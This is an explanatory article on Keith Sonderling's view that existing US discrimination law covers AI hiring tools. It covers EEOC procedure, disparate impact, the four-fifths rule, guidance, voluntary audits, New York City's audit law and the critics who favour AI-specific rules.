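# Keith Sonderling on AI hiring tools and employment discrimination law

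## Hiring discrimination law and the EEOC's AI initiative

Many employers in the United States now use software to help decide whom to hire. Some programs scan résumés for keywords, and some chatbots turn away applicants who lack a stated qualification. Others score applicants on their speech in a recorded interview or their performance in an online game. Here, "AI hiring tool" means any software that uses algorithms to advertise jobs or to screen, interview, score or rank applicants. Congress wrote the main laws against job discrimination long before such tools existed. Keith Sonderling, a Republican member of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2020 to 2024, became a leading advocate of the view that those laws already cover the tools, and that guidance and employers' own audits would do more good than new rules for AI.

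Sonderling began as an employment lawyer in Florida, advising and defending employers, and joined the Department of Labor in 2017. He served as deputy and acting administrator of its Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal laws on pay and family leave. George Washington University Law School's biography, *Keith E. Sonderling*, credits him with writing many opinion letters (an agency's written answers on how the law applies to stated facts) and playing a large part in creating a program for employers to audit their own pay practices. The program recovered over $7 million for almost 11,000 workers. The Senate confirmed him to the EEOC in 2020. He was its vice chair until January 2021, left in August 2024, and returned to the Labor Department as deputy secretary in March 2025, as Freking (2026) reported in *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*. He became acting secretary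 in April 2026. On 30 September 2026 the Senate confirmed him as Secretary of Labor by 47 votes to 41, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary* (2026).

### How the EEOC works

The EEOC's central statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The agency also enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and the federal law against age discrimination. The President nominates the agency's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President also picks the chair, who can issue some documents alone, but regulations and formal enforcement guidance need a vote of the Commission.

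Enforcement normally begins with a charge, a signed statement in which a worker or applicant accuses an employer of discrimination and asks the EEOC to act. According to the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the charge must be filed within 180 days of the alleged violation, or within 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. The EEOC then investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it first tries to settle with the employer, and a lawsuit may follow if that fails.

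This procedure works badly for people who do not know that software rejected them. Title VII's commissioner charge avoids this problem because it needs no complaining worker. According to Butler and White (2021) in *AI Hiring Tools Could Draw Increased EEOC Scrutiny*, an EEOC field office usually proposes the charge, headquarters passes proposals to the commissioners in rotation, and a commissioner decides whether to sign. A commissioner can also file a charge directly with a field office, and any person or organization may ask for one. The case then proceeds like any other, with document requests and, if necessary, a subpoena, except that the commissioner who signed the charge takes no part in deciding whether discrimination occurred.

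The EEOC has less power to make rules than to investigate. Under Title VII it can issue regulations on procedure, but not binding rules on what counts as discrimination. Its guidance can only explain duties that the statute already imposes. Claims Journal's *EEOC Scraps Guidance That Expanded Workplace Protections for LGBTQ Workers* (2026) reported that Andrea Lucas, the current Republican chair, relied on that distinction in January 2026 when the Commission repealed guidance on workplace harassment. She argued that the earlier Commission had used the guidance to impose new obligations. To get a binding Title VII rule for AI hiring tools, the EEOC would therefore have to ask Congress.

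### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. One, disparate treatment, involves treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the person suing must show intent. Charlotte Burrows, the Democrat who chaired the EEOC from 2021, gave an example at an October 2023 event (Brookings Institution transcript, *AI in Employment and Hiring*, 2023). An employer's online application form asked for a date of birth and automatically rejected men over 60 and women over 55. The software was simple, and a person had plainly chosen the cut-offs. The EEOC sued and the employer settled.

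An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate, if a neutral practice harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court established the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma for jobs that had not needed one, in a place where schools had failed Black residents. Burrows gave the example of an AI screening tool trained mostly on men's résumés. Although nobody had set out to exclude women, the tool learned to favor résumés like those and marked down applicants who listed women's basketball or a women's college.

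A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, which the EEOC (2021) laid out in a letter to senators:

1. The person challenging the practice shows that it excludes a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages that, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

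Employers usually meet the second step with validation, meaning evidence that a test measures what the job requires. The standards for that evidence are in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted with the Justice Department, the Labor Department's contract-compliance office and the Civil Service Commission. The test has to relate to the particular job, so a general measure of ability is not enough.

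### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, the rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines is that a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the most successful group's rate suggests disparate impact. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé-screening tool sends 100 of the men and 35 of the women to interview. The selection rate is 50% for men and 35% for women. The women's rate is therefore 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

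The employer now has good reason to examine the tool, and a rejected woman has some evidence for the first step of a case. The tool could still be lawful if the employer can validate it and there is no better alternative.

The ratio also does not account for the number of applicants. In the example, the gap between men and women is about 2.5 standard errors, above the usual statistical cut-off of roughly 2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tool had passed 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. With many applicants, a tool can satisfy the rule even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. A tool that passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is about seven standard errors. Hiring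 software often screens applicants in such large numbers, so an employer or vendor (a company that builds or sells such tools) that checks only the four-fifths ratio can miss a real disparity.

The rule can also fail when an employer's reputation discourages Black job seekers from applying, because selection rates count only those who apply. Burrows complained at Brookings that people had come to treat the rule as a bright line, and said the EEOC used more sophisticated analysis before accusing an employer of breaking the law.

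### From the senators' letter to the launch

The EEOC held a public meeting on "big data" in employment in 2016 but issued no guidance on AI afterwards. On 8 December 2020 Senator Michael Bennet and nine Democratic colleagues wrote to Janet Dhillon, then the agency's Republican chair. They asked whether the agency had ever investigated hiring technologies, whether it could study them without a charge of discrimination, and whether it planned guidance. The senators argued that applicants could not detect or challenge discriminatory tools on their own (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Colleagues Call on EEOC to Clarify Authority to Investigate Bias*, 2020).

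The EEOC's reply of 15 January 2021 frankly described its limits. To its knowledge, it had never received a charge about such technology. Employers were unlikely to hand over data voluntarily, since the data could be used against them, and no court would enforce a subpoena without an underlying charge. Trade secrets were a further obstacle. Even a successful study might not generalize, because vendors often fit a tool to each employer's existing staff, and the same product could exclude women at one company and not at another. The agency was confident that the law's basic requirements generally applied to these tools in the same way as to older hiring practices. It stated this view while Sonderling was still new there and had not yet argued it at length in articles such as "The Promise and the Peril".

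The claim that no charge existed is open to some doubt. Proskauer's *EEOC Prepares to Tackle Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias* (2021) reported at least two EEOC investigations of allegedly discriminatory algorithms as early as October 2019. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the EEOC read the senators' question narrowly, though enforcement had barely started on either account.

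Burrows launched the Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative on 28 October 2021. The EEOC (2021) announced five steps: set up an internal working group, hold listening sessions, gather information on how employers adopt and design the tools and on the tools' effects, identify promising practices, and issue technical assistance. Technical assistance is guidance that explains existing law and creates no new duties. The plan required no new statute or regulation.

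### The documents of 2022 and 2023

The initiative's first guidance, on 12 May 2022, dealt with disability. Burrows explained at Brookings that public debate had concentrated on race and sex, and that employers who handled disability in the same way would get it wrong. The EEOC identified three main ways in which a tool could lead an employer to violate the ADA:

- The employer fails to provide a reasonable accommodation, such as an oral version of a keyboard test for someone with limited use of their hands.
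- The tool "screens out" a person who could do the job, with an accommodation if the law requires one. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may screen out an applicant who stopped working for medical treatment.
- The tool asks about disability, or amounts to a medical examination, before the employer has made a conditional job offer.

Group statistics do little to settle disability cases, because a single unlawfully rejected applicant is enough for a violation. Vendors who call a tool "bias-free" usually mean free of race and sex bias. Validation does not solve the problem either, since a memory game may measure memory accurately in most people and still fail a blind applicant with an excellent memory. The EEOC advised employers to tell applicants what a tool measures and how to request an accommodation, and to measure necessary skills directly instead of inferring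 them from correlated traits. The Justice Department issued its own document on AI and disability the same day.

On 25 April 2023 Burrows and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a short *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues). The four agencies warned that automated systems could "perpetuate unlawful bias" and said that existing legal authorities applied to them, in passages quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). Burrows later said the aim was to correct a growing impression that AI operated in a "law-free zone", but also thought that new legal powers might be needed and would be welcome.

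The EEOC's Title VII guidance, *Select Issues* (2023), followed on 18 May 2023. It treated an algorithmic tool as a "selection procedure" under the Uniform Guidelines whenever an employer used it to make or inform a hiring decision. An employer could be liable for a vendor's tool, even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no disparate impact. Passing the four-fifths rule might not be a sufficient defense, so the EEOC advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on that rule or on statistical significance. It also encouraged employers to keep checking their own results.

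Developers can produce several versions of an algorithm that predict performance about equally well, and the EEOC warned that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version that had been under consideration. This applies the third step of a disparate-impact case to ordinary software development. The guidance did not cover disparate treatment or explain how to validate an AI tool, which an employer needs to know as soon as it finds a disparity. Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray (2023), in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found it not "particularly trenchant". They also advised employers to consult a lawyer before adjusting a tool to reduce disparate impact, because the change could raise a disparate-treatment problem. The EEOC has since removed both guidance documents from its website.

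### Sonderling's part in the initiative

Sonderling spoke publicly about AI months before the EEOC launched its AI initiative. Employment Law This Week's *EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling on the Agency's Outlook for 2021* (2021) advertised a briefing on AI bias with Sonderling for 23 March 2021. Sonderling spoke most clearly in a 1 September interview for Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021), calling it unfair for employers to face lawsuits over AI when the responsible agency "has said nothing". Sonderling wanted the EEOC to explain how its laws applied. Sonderling also expressed interest in using a commissioner charge, since workers rarely knew that employers had used software to assess them, and said that whatever an algorithm's designers intended, "we're going to look at the results". At an EEOC webinar that month, Sonderling confirmed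 that the most relevant guidance was the Uniform Guidelines, by then more than 40 years old.

Eight weeks after the interview, Burrows announced an initiative that promised such guidance. Sonderling may have helped bring it about, but the senators had asked for the same thing, and the agency had been looking at the subject since 2016. The launch announcement quoted only Burrows. Sonderling promoted the initiative afterwards, and in December 2021 he invited members of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, to contribute to it.

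No commissioner, including Sonderling, voted on the guidance. Both documents carry a note that the EEOC issued them "upon approval of the Chair", and Paretti and colleagues confirm that technical assistance does not go to the full Commission. In May 2023 the Commission had two Democrats, two Republicans and an empty seat, so a majority would have required a Republican vote, but Burrows, as Chair, could publish the guidance without one. The guidance is therefore not evidence that Sonderling endorsed every point in it, even though it responded to his call for clarity.

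In 2024, Sonderling and Lucas voted against the Commission's decision to file a brief in *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action against a vendor of hiring software, according to Seyfarth (2024). The brief supported holding AI vendors directly liable under the laws the EEOC enforces. On leaving that year, Sonderling told Law360 that raising the agency's visibility on AI had been one of the successes of the job (*EEOC's Sonderling Touts AI, Compliance Work As Successes*).

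## Sonderling's case for applying existing law to AI hiring tools

Sonderling made the case at length in *The Promise and The Peril* (Sonderling, Kelley and Casimir, 2022), a law review article published a year after the EEOC launched its AI initiative. The article described how AI could help or harm fair employment, surveyed federal, state, local and foreign responses, and examined several proposals for further regulation, some of which would need legislation. Given that the United States had no comprehensive federal framework for AI, the article itself recommended a "deregulatory approach" that would "maintain and spur further innovation". It ended with best practices for employers.

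Although described as "deregulatory," the authors' approach would still apply discrimination law to software. According to a passage quoted in Eightfold's *Deregulating AI in HR*, a podcast from a company that sells hiring software, the approach "properly utilizes the existing employment discrimination framework" and the resources agencies already have. Employers would remain liable under the older statutes, without additional rules written for AI.

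Sonderling's case for applying existing law was partly a policy preference and partly a description of the EEOC's limits. At the Federalist Society's *AI Policy Roundup* panel in June 2024, he said that the agency regulates employment decisions and must keep to them until Congress gives it authority over technology. That is a fair account of the EEOC's powers, but it does not show that Congress should leave them unchanged. To show that, Sonderling had to argue that the old laws work well on the new tools, which he did mostly in speeches and interviews.

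### How a tool can reduce bias or spread it

Sonderling wanted the technology to succeed. In a 2022 interview, Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Keith Sonderling*, he said that a company hiring thousands of people cannot have recruiters interview every applicant, and that recruiters were biased long before companies used hiring software. He cited studies in which applicants did better after removing signs of their race or national origin from their résumés. Software can hide an applicant's name, which has no bearing on ability but may suggest race, sex, religion or national origin. It can also hide less direct clues, such as a graduation date or a sports team.

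Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job. A recruiter assumes from their names that 50 are white and 50 are Black, and invites 15 of those assumed white and 9 of those assumed Black to interview. If software hides the names and nothing else on the résumés suggests race, the recruiter should end up inviting about 12 from each group. A biased manager can still reject Black applicants after meeting them. Sonderling accepted this, but thought more Black applicants would at least get past the first stage.

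Sonderling made a similar argument for interview transcripts. A manager who reads an applicant's answers without seeing the applicant does not learn whether the applicant is pregnant or uses a wheelchair. But he also warned that speech software might pick up 50% of what a person with a strong foreign accent says and 99% of what a native speaker says. If the applicant with the accent answers nine of ten questions well and the native speaker answers six well, software that scores only what it transcribes would give them about 4.5 and 5.9, ranking the weaker applicant higher.

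The same fault affects everyone with a similar accent. If 500 of an employer's 10,000 applicants have such an accent, the tool marks down all 500, far more people than one prejudiced interviewer could meet. Hiring tools also make deliberate discrimination faster. In Rocket-Hire's 2024 interview *EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling’s Take on Ethics & Regulation*, Sonderling contrasted a manager who has to search paper résumés for women's names with one who can exclude women "with a few clicks".

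Both possibilities are real, but the examples do not show which is more common. Sonderling usually said that AI helps when employers design it carefully and use it properly. This is hard to dispute, and it gives little reason to prefer guidance over new rules. He also insisted that a person must keep checking the tool's decisions, which is sensible but brings back the human judgment whose bias the tool was supposed to remove.

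### Judging decisions by their results

Sonderling often said that the EEOC's laws were old but not outdated. He argued that employers make only a few kinds of employment decisions: hiring, firing, promotion, pay, training and benefits. Hiring software makes or assists one of these decisions and does not add a new kind, so a statute that covers them all also covers the software.

Applying existing law works well for tools that screen or score applicants, but it is harder for targeted job advertisements. Federal law covers these advertisements too, and Sonderling told Rocket-Hire that an employer who shows one only to people aged 20 to 25 may face claims from qualified older workers. But someone who never sees the advertisement has no reason to suspect discrimination. Sonderling thought targeted advertisements were worse in this respect than the pre-1964 notices telling women not to apply,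 which women could at least read.

Sonderling argued that liability is the same whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, and that an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the computer. Johnathan Smith, who had recently left a senior post in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, agreed at the Federalist Society panel that existing laws apply. He added that agencies still had to work out what disparate treatment and disparate impact look like in these systems, how to prove liability, and which remedies would work.

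Disparate treatment requires intent, which software lacks, so Sonderling looked at the intent of the person using it. A manager who filters a diverse pool of applicants to see only men aged 20 to 25 is discriminating intentionally, and the software only makes it quicker. If nobody chose to exclude a group, the challenger has to rely on disparate impact.

Sonderling argued that investigators do not need to examine the code. He thought that trying to understand algorithms would be a "tremendous distraction" for an agency that could not keep up with technology companies. Investigators have never had direct access to a manager's thoughts either. He told Rocket-Hire that investigators should look at who applied and what skills the employer asked for, then compare selection rates between groups. If the rates differ enough, they ask the usual questions about justification and alternatives.

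This argument is convincing for the first step of a disparate-impact case. An investigator with a list of applicants and a list of those the tool passed can calculate selection rates without reading any code. The later steps require more knowledge of the tool. An employer has to show that it measures something the job requires, which is difficult if nobody can say what it measures. A challenger who proposes a less discriminatory version has to know what other versions could do. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that the opacity of algorithms also makes causation harder to prove. In disability cases, selection rates are not enough to decide the matter.

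Some evidence supports Sonderling on validation. Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the EEOC, led a task force of about 40 people, including lawyers for workers and employers, psychologists, statisticians and AI developers. After 18 months, they concluded that most AI tools can be validated under existing legal standards, according to David Fortney, an employers' lawyer who described the work in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 259* (2023). The mix of members makes this conclusion more persuasive than a vendor's assurance, but it doesn't show how many employers have validated their tools.

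Smith gave the example of the Justice Department applying an old statute, the Fair Housing Act, to Meta's advertising algorithms. The department alleged that Black and white users saw different housing advertisements. In the settlement, Meta withdrew one algorithm and built a system to reduce the disparities, and it planned to extend that system to job advertisements. The case supports Sonderling's view that new legislation is not always necessary. But the remedy changed how the software distributed advertisements, so someone had to understand how it worked. An agency may be able to prove a violation from results alone but still need technical help to correct it.

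### The record a tool leaves

Employers rarely admit to discrimination, so investigators question managers under oath or hope to find an incriminating note on a résumé. Sonderling argued at the Federalist Society panel that AI gives investigators better evidence, a "contemporaneous record" of what the employer asked the tool to do, including the skills it requested and any unlawful preference. The record could also clear an employer that used the tool properly. He told Deloitte that rejected applicants could benefit too, because an employer with clear criteria could tell them which skills they lacked. This assumes that the employer can and will explain the tool's decisions.

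In one of Sonderling's examples, a manager sets a hiring filter to "men, 20 to 25", and a log of that setting is powerful evidence of intent. In another, a company asked a résumé-screening program to find more people like its best workers, and the program identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the best predictors of success.

The instruction in the Jared case was neutral. An investigator who read only the instruction would find nothing unlawful and might even count it in the employer's favor. The bias came from the program's training examples, which were drawn from the existing workforce. Performance ratings can also introduce bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenges of Workplace Discrimination and Privacy* (2021) warns that a biased supervisor's evaluations lead to systematically biased predictions of job performance. A record of the employer's instructions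 therefore doesn't show what the model learned from past data.

A fuller record would include the training data and each applicant's score and outcome. Sonderling addressed part of this when he told Rocket-Hire that an employer would have to produce training data in court and could not excuse itself by saying that the vendor held it. Requiring that data strengthens his argument, but it also brings investigators closer to the technical questions he hoped to avoid. The argument from records depends on the argument from results, because selection rates might reveal a case like Jared's even when the instructions look harmless.

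Sonderling admitted in 2024 that applicants seldom know enough to complain. He added that the EEOC's charge form has no box for AI, so staff would have to pick out the relevant cases from more than 80,000 new charges a year. He expected little increase in AI cases until states and foreign governments required employers to disclose the tools, which would make enforcement of existing law depend on new rules made elsewhere.

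### Guidance and opinion letters

Sonderling wanted agencies to explain the existing rules before anyone wrote new ones. He told Deloitte that employers might feel more comfortable buying AI products if the EEOC gave them guidance. The technical assistance of 2022 and 2023 partly met that request. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Sonderling and Kelley (2022) favored opinion letters, a more specific form of guidance. Most of their examples came from the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, where Sonderling had worked, but much of their reasoning also applies to hiring software.

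Anyone can ask the EEOC for a formal opinion letter on a particular set of facts, but the agency can decline. If it answers, the commissioners vote on the letter and the agency's legal counsel signs it. An employer that follows the letter in good faith may have a defense if a worker sues. The idea dates from the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, which Congress passed after Supreme Court decisions on wage law led to a flood of lawsuits. A similar defense exists under Title VII and the age discrimination law, but not under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A letter could therefore explain how to avoid screening out disabled applicants, but it would not give an employer that relied on it this defense under the Act.

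Sonderling and Kelley preferred letters to general guidance because letters answer questions that employers and workers actually have. The Wage and Hour Division issued 318 letters between 2003 and 2009. The Obama administration replaced them with broad "Administrator's Interpretations" and published only seven of these between 2010 and 2016. The division then returned to letters and issued 80 between 2017 and 2021. The EEOC used letters much less. When HR Dive summarized the article, the EEOC had issued five since April 2020.

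One of the Labor Department's letters is a useful precedent for software. In 2019 an employer asked about a payroll program that rounded workers' clock-in and clock-out times. The division approved the practice as long as workers were paid, over time, for all the hours they worked. It applied a 1938 statute by looking at the program's effect on wages, much as Sonderling proposed to judge hiring tools by their effect on applicants.

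Unlike a rounding formula, which is short and stays the same, a hiring model may change when its vendor retrains it, and a letter protects an employer only while the facts match those in its request. The same product can also affect applicants differently at different companies, so a letter to one employer might be of little use to another. Employment Law Worldview also doubted that employers with an unusual problem could wait weeks or months for an answer.

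By the standard of *The Sword and the Shield*, the EEOC's AI guidance was second best to a formal letter. It was general rather than a response to one employer's facts. Also, the Chair alone had approved it, whereas the Title VII defense covers reliance on a written interpretation or opinion "of the Commission". An employer that had followed the guidance would therefore probably have had a weaker claim to the defense than one with a letter.

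Critics call opinion letters "get out of jail free cards". Sonderling and Kelley replied that an employer must prove it relied on the letter in good faith, and loses the defense if it left out important facts or did something different in practice. Many letters also go against employers. These are good answers to the charge that letters excuse deliberate violations, but they are weaker when the agency has misread the law. A court may then find that a worker suffered discrimination and still deny compensation because the employer relied on the agency. Sonderling and Kelley would blame the agency's interpretation, which is fair to the employer but does not compensate the worker.

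They also saw letters as an aid to rulemaking, since an agency can use them to test a position before proposing a rule or to clarify details afterwards. The Labor Department can do this with wage rules, but the EEOC cannot make binding rules on discrimination under Title VII. In *The EEOC's Identity Crisis*, Stemler and Prenkert (2026) recommend giving it that power, along with an advisory board for guidance. Sonderling's approach does not include the option of binding rules.

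### Voluntary audits and private standards

Sonderling encouraged employers to audit a tool before using it and again every year, because jobs and applicants change. In the Rocket-Hire interview, he stressed that the data must come from the employer's own applicants for the particular job, and that the comparison should account for the local labor market. The EEOC would give no weight to data from other companies. He also advised employers to limit access to trained staff, so that a biased manager cannot misuse a sound tool. If the audit reveals a disparity, the employer can change the tool before anyone is denied a job because of it.

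Employers had a practical reason to take this advice. Sonderling described EEOC investigators with limited time visiting two companies. One can explain why it chose its vendor, what data it used, how the skills it requested relate to the job and what tests it ran. The other knows only that the vendor promised diversity and better hiring. Sonderling expected the first company to be in a much better position. His prediction about investigators is plausible, but a company with careful records is still liable if its tool has a disparate impact that it cannot justify.

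The advice resembles the self-audit program for pay that Sonderling helped develop at the Labor Department. That program recovered roughly $640 per worker, based on totals in the Federalist Society's biography of him. This suggests that some employers will look for their own violations and pay for them. Self-audits are harder to apply to hiring because it is often impossible to say which rejected applicant would have got the job, whereas payroll records show how much an employer owes. The pay program also got money to workers, while an employer can keep a voluntary bias audit to itself.

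Auditing a tool on an employer's own data before using it is also difficult, because the tool has not yet assessed any of that employer's applicants. A large company can run the tool on past applications, but a small one may have too few for a reliable result. Employers have no agreed test to pass either. Sonderling warned that the four-fifths rule is only one of several methods the EEOC may use, and that court cases become contests between statistical experts. An employer might pass its own audit and fail the EEOC's, and a poor result could become evidence against it. He acknowledged that audits cost money, but thought employers should treat them as part of the price of the software.

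Sonderling and Kelley (2023), in *Filling the Void*, looked beyond individual employers to private standards for AI in general. Many large companies had published AI principles, and a growing number had produced templates, checklists and policies for responsible use. Universities and civil rights groups had also written ethical guidelines. Sonderling and Kelley wanted the private sector to work with government and remain "at the vanguard" of the national discussion. They described a widening "regulatory void". This seems to conflict with Sonderling's insistence that the law already covers AI hiring tools, but both claims can be true if the void concerns AI as a whole, or the practical detail that a statute from 1964 cannot supply.

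Private groups can produce that detail faster than Congress, but nobody has to follow it. The Rocket-Hire interviewer, who advises companies on hiring tests, complained that vendors' websites all promise "no bias" because the claim is easy to make. Sonderling had noticed the same promises and advised buyers to question vendors and test the products themselves.

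## Where Sonderling and supporters of AI-specific rules disagree

Supporters of AI-specific rules start from the concern that rejected applicants won't know whether an employer followed Sonderling's advice on audits and vendors. Matthew Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called limited transparency "the number one barrier to enforcement right now" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025). Scherer said that most workers have no idea when an employer uses AI in hiring, and that those who generally know it is being used cannot tell what it measures.

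Johnathan Smith, the former Justice Department official, made a similar point about Meta's housing advertisements. At the Federalist Society panel in June 2024, he imagined himself and Sonderling as neighbors looking for a house. Smith, who is Black, would see different advertisements from Sonderling and would find out only if they compared screens. He also said his old division was full of lawyers who knew a lot about civil rights but very little about how AI works. He concluded that "statutes need to be updated" and pointed to states and cities whose discrimination laws already go further than federal law.

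Charlotte Burrows was open to new legal powers while she chaired the EEOC and remained open to them after leaving the agency. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) called the law against unjustified disparate impact "not a complete answer" to discriminatory or badly designed AI. She warned that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She defends the existing law at length and does not specify what new laws should contain.

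None of these critics thinks AI is exempt from the old statutes. Smith helped draft the four agencies' joint statement of 2023, which Sonderling cites to support his own view. Burrows's main example of the law being applied would support Sonderling's view equally well. In 2021 the EEOC won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected using a test that it could not connect to the job, although many of them had driven trucks before. Sonderling and the critics disagree over whether such laws are enough when the test is hidden.

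Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further than Sonderling and proposed a "learning period moratorium" on major new AI regulation. Smith agreed that governments should be patient, and praised the health department for trimming the AI part of a proposed discrimination rule after public comments. But he feared that declaring a pause would encourage companies to exploit it as much as they could before it ended.

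### Complaints about tools that applicants cannot see

Sonderling conceded much of Scherer's point nine months before Scherer made it. He told the June 2024 panel that AI cases would stay rare until states and foreign governments required disclosure. If an employer had to disclose that an algorithm would assess applicants, which vendor supplied it and what it measured, a rejected applicant might have reason to suspect the tool and go to the EEOC.

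This is a large concession because Sonderling's case for existing law relies on investigators comparing results and reading records, which they can do only after an investigation opens.

The cases so far are consistent with what he said. Alice Wang, an employment lawyer at Littler Mendelson, told Bloomberg Government in March 2025 that use of AI in hiring had "exploded" without a matching rise in lawsuits or EEOC charges. Some of the few complaints were about tools that applicants could see. That month a deaf Indigenous woman filed charges against her employer, Intuit, and the interview company HireVue over an automated video interview for a promotion. The American Civil Liberties Union's complaints about the consulting firm Aon were about a personality test and other assessments, which candidates also know they are taking. All three companies deny the allegations.

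An applicant rejected by a résumé filter sees no such sign. *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the case behind Burrows's example of the age cut-offs, arose because an applicant tested whether a different date of birth would change the result. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, it immediately rejected the applicant, who had given a real date of birth, then offered an interview after the applicant reapplied the next day with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The EEOC sued in 2022, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants.

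The experiment worked because the form had one obvious field to change and the answer came immediately. Discrimination would be much harder to detect in a model that weighs hundreds of details in a résumé, especially if a recruiter sends the rejection three weeks later.

### What a commissioner charge could do

The commissioner charge, which Sonderling had shown interest in using, does not depend on what applicants know, and it meets the requirement that the EEOC have a charge to support a subpoena. The agency can investigate age discrimination without a charge, because the age statute lets it act on its own initiative.

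The commissioner still needs grounds to suspect a particular employer. In *EEOC v. Shell Oil* (1984), the Supreme Court said a commissioner alleging a pattern of discrimination should identify, as far as possible, the groups harmed, the jobs involved, the methods used and the period. A published audit or a researcher's experiment might supply those details. Without such evidence, a commissioner knows little more about a hidden tool than the applicants do, so the power to file charges would work best alongside a duty to disclose.

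The public cannot tell whether Sonderling ever signed a commissioner charge about AI, because EEOC investigations are confidential unless they lead to a lawsuit. A charge that ended in a private settlement would not become public. His explanation for the shortage of cases in June 2024 dealt with charges from workers.

### New York City's audit law

Sonderling and his critics are closer on audits than on disclosure. In November 2024 he told Felsberg and Lazzarotti (2024), in *We Get AI for Work*, that yearly bias audits were "a good thing" because they give employers a fixed date to recheck a tool. He said most employers do nothing similar for their current job descriptions. He also liked the audits that some laws require before a tool is used. But he wanted employers to adopt audits voluntarily, and warned against regulation so burdensome that it would put them off the technology.

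New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no pass mark. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

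Sonderling objected that the city's law covers too little. Federal law also applies to pay, training, benefits and dismissals, and it protects workers from discrimination by age, religion and disability. An employer that passes the city's audit might therefore feel a "false sense of security".

iTutorGroup's cut-offs show how serious the gap is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men are over 60 and 15 of the women are over 55. The form rejects those 25 people and passes everyone else, so the selection rates are 90% for men and 85% for women. The women's rate is 94% of the men's, which looks harmless in a published summary. The audit does not measure age, and so would miss the fact that the form had rejected every applicant above the cut-offs.

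He also complained that some employers could use other companies' data. The city's rules allow this in certain cases, such as when an employer has never used the tool before. That helps a small company with few past applicants, but the result may be a poor guide to how the tool will treat the company's own applicants.

A broader law could fix both faults, but compliance is a harder problem. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can override a human decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters'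 judgment counts for more and conclude that it has nothing to publish. Neither the students nor an applicant could check that decision from outside.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. The interviewees said that the law left important terms unclear and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about the tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Staff also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line.

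These results are evidence against Local Law 144 as the city wrote and enforced it. They are weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, since an active regulator with a clearer definition might do better. The city had mostly waited for complaints, but the missing notice is what would have prompted applicants to complain. The results also give little support to the voluntary approach. Employers may run private audits that outsiders cannot see, but if so few publish audits under threat of a daily fine, even fewer are likely to publish them without that threat.

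### The cost of disclosure

Sonderling worried that disclosure rules might give applicants more rights against software than they have against people. An employer rarely tells a rejected candidate exactly why it preferred someone else. If the law requires employers to give an explanation and a chance to contest it only when they use software, some may give up a tool that would have treated applicants more fairly.

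The objection has some force against a duty to explain and reconsider every rejection, which could be expensive for a company with thousands of applicants, but it is weak against a simple notice that the tool exists. Sonderling offered no evidence that notices drive employers away, and his own account of why AI cases are rare implies that applicants need such notices.

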